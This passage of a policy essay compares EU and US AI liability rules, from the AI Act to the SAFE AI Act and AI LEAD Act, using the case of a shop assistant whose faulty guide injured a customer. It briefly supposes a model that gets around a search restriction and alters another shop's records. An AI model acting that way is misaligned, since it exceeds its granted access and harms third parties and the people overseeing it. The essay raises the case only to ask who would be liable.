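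The Act originally applied the high-risk rules to listed uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so firms with listed uses should check which date now applies.

The Act does not entitle the customer to compensation for his wrist. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims easier but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain.

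The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may fill part of the gap. It treats software as a product and allows claims against the makers of defective components. It covers only products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. It does not count information as a product, so a court would have to decide whether defective software or only bad advice injured the customer. He would probably do better to sue the shop for negligence under national law.

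### The American proposals

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. These laws might give the owner better information about her model, but they are not mainly about compensating an injured customer, who would have to rely largely on ordinary state law on negligence and defective products.

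The SAFE AI Act would go further. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft followed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes safety requirements for frontier models, civil penalties for violations, and an option for states to adopt stronger protections. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they would not help the customer directly.

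The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The customer is probably a third party, since he has no contract with the model's developer, but it is doubtful that writing a poor guide counts as an action against him. The rule would fit much better if the model had got around a restriction while searching and altered another shop's records. Neither the search service nor the image generator's maker seems to be the kind of developer the draft is meant to cover.

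Most of the bill's measures would also not start until 18 months after it became law, so if it became law in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would have independent organisations evaluate advanced models, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. These measures all focus on the model and its developer, so the shop's combined assistant could still reach customers without any outside test.

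Other bills deal with liability more directly:

- The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, separates developers from deployers, who use or operate a product. As the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains, "developer" includes anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies a product, so the shop could be both.
- The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, reports Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
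- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. It would not apply to the shelf.

The AI LEAD Act has the most useful test for this case. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, someone who claims a design was defective generally has to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The customer could point to the table of fixings as the shop's reasonable alternative. It would be much harder to name an alternative design for the model that would have prevented this error.

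Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Model makers or assemblers

One reason to place duties on model makers is that an improvement to a single model can protect the customers of thousands of firms. Almost all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Only the developer can retrain the model, and it can spread the cost of testing over all its users. It can also afford to pay compensation. If only the shop is liable, and it has €20,000 and no insurance, a customer who wins €60,000 is left €40,000 short.

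The argument for holding assemblers and deployers responsible is that they know more about how the assistant will be used. The owner chose the parts and the purpose, and decided that nobody would check the guides. Narayanan and Kapoor point out, in discussing misuse, that a model often lacks the information that would show whether its output is harmful, and the same applies here. A developer that had to pay for every accident might raise its prices or forbid whole categories of use, including many harmless ones. The developer of an open-weight model could not find out who was using it.

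Economists who study law often recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In the case of the shelf, that is clearly the shop. If the model had altered another shop's records, the developer would more likely be liable, because the shop's owner neither asked for this nor had much reason to expect it. She would share the responsibility if she had given the model access it did not need.

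This approach seems better than making one side responsible for everything, but it leaves the customer to find out what went wrong, which is hard when the shop kept only the finished guide. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the Trump administration's support for legal liability to lead to conflicts over who pays. If each company can blame a component made by another, an injured person could wait years.

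One solution is to let the customer claim the full amount from the shop, which could then recover a share from any supplier at fault. The customer would only have to pursue one business, and the shop would have a strong reason to keep records and buy insurance. But a small firm usually has to accept a large developer's standard contract, which may limit how much the firm can recover. Unless the law restricts such limits, the shop could end up paying for the developer's mistakes as well as its own.
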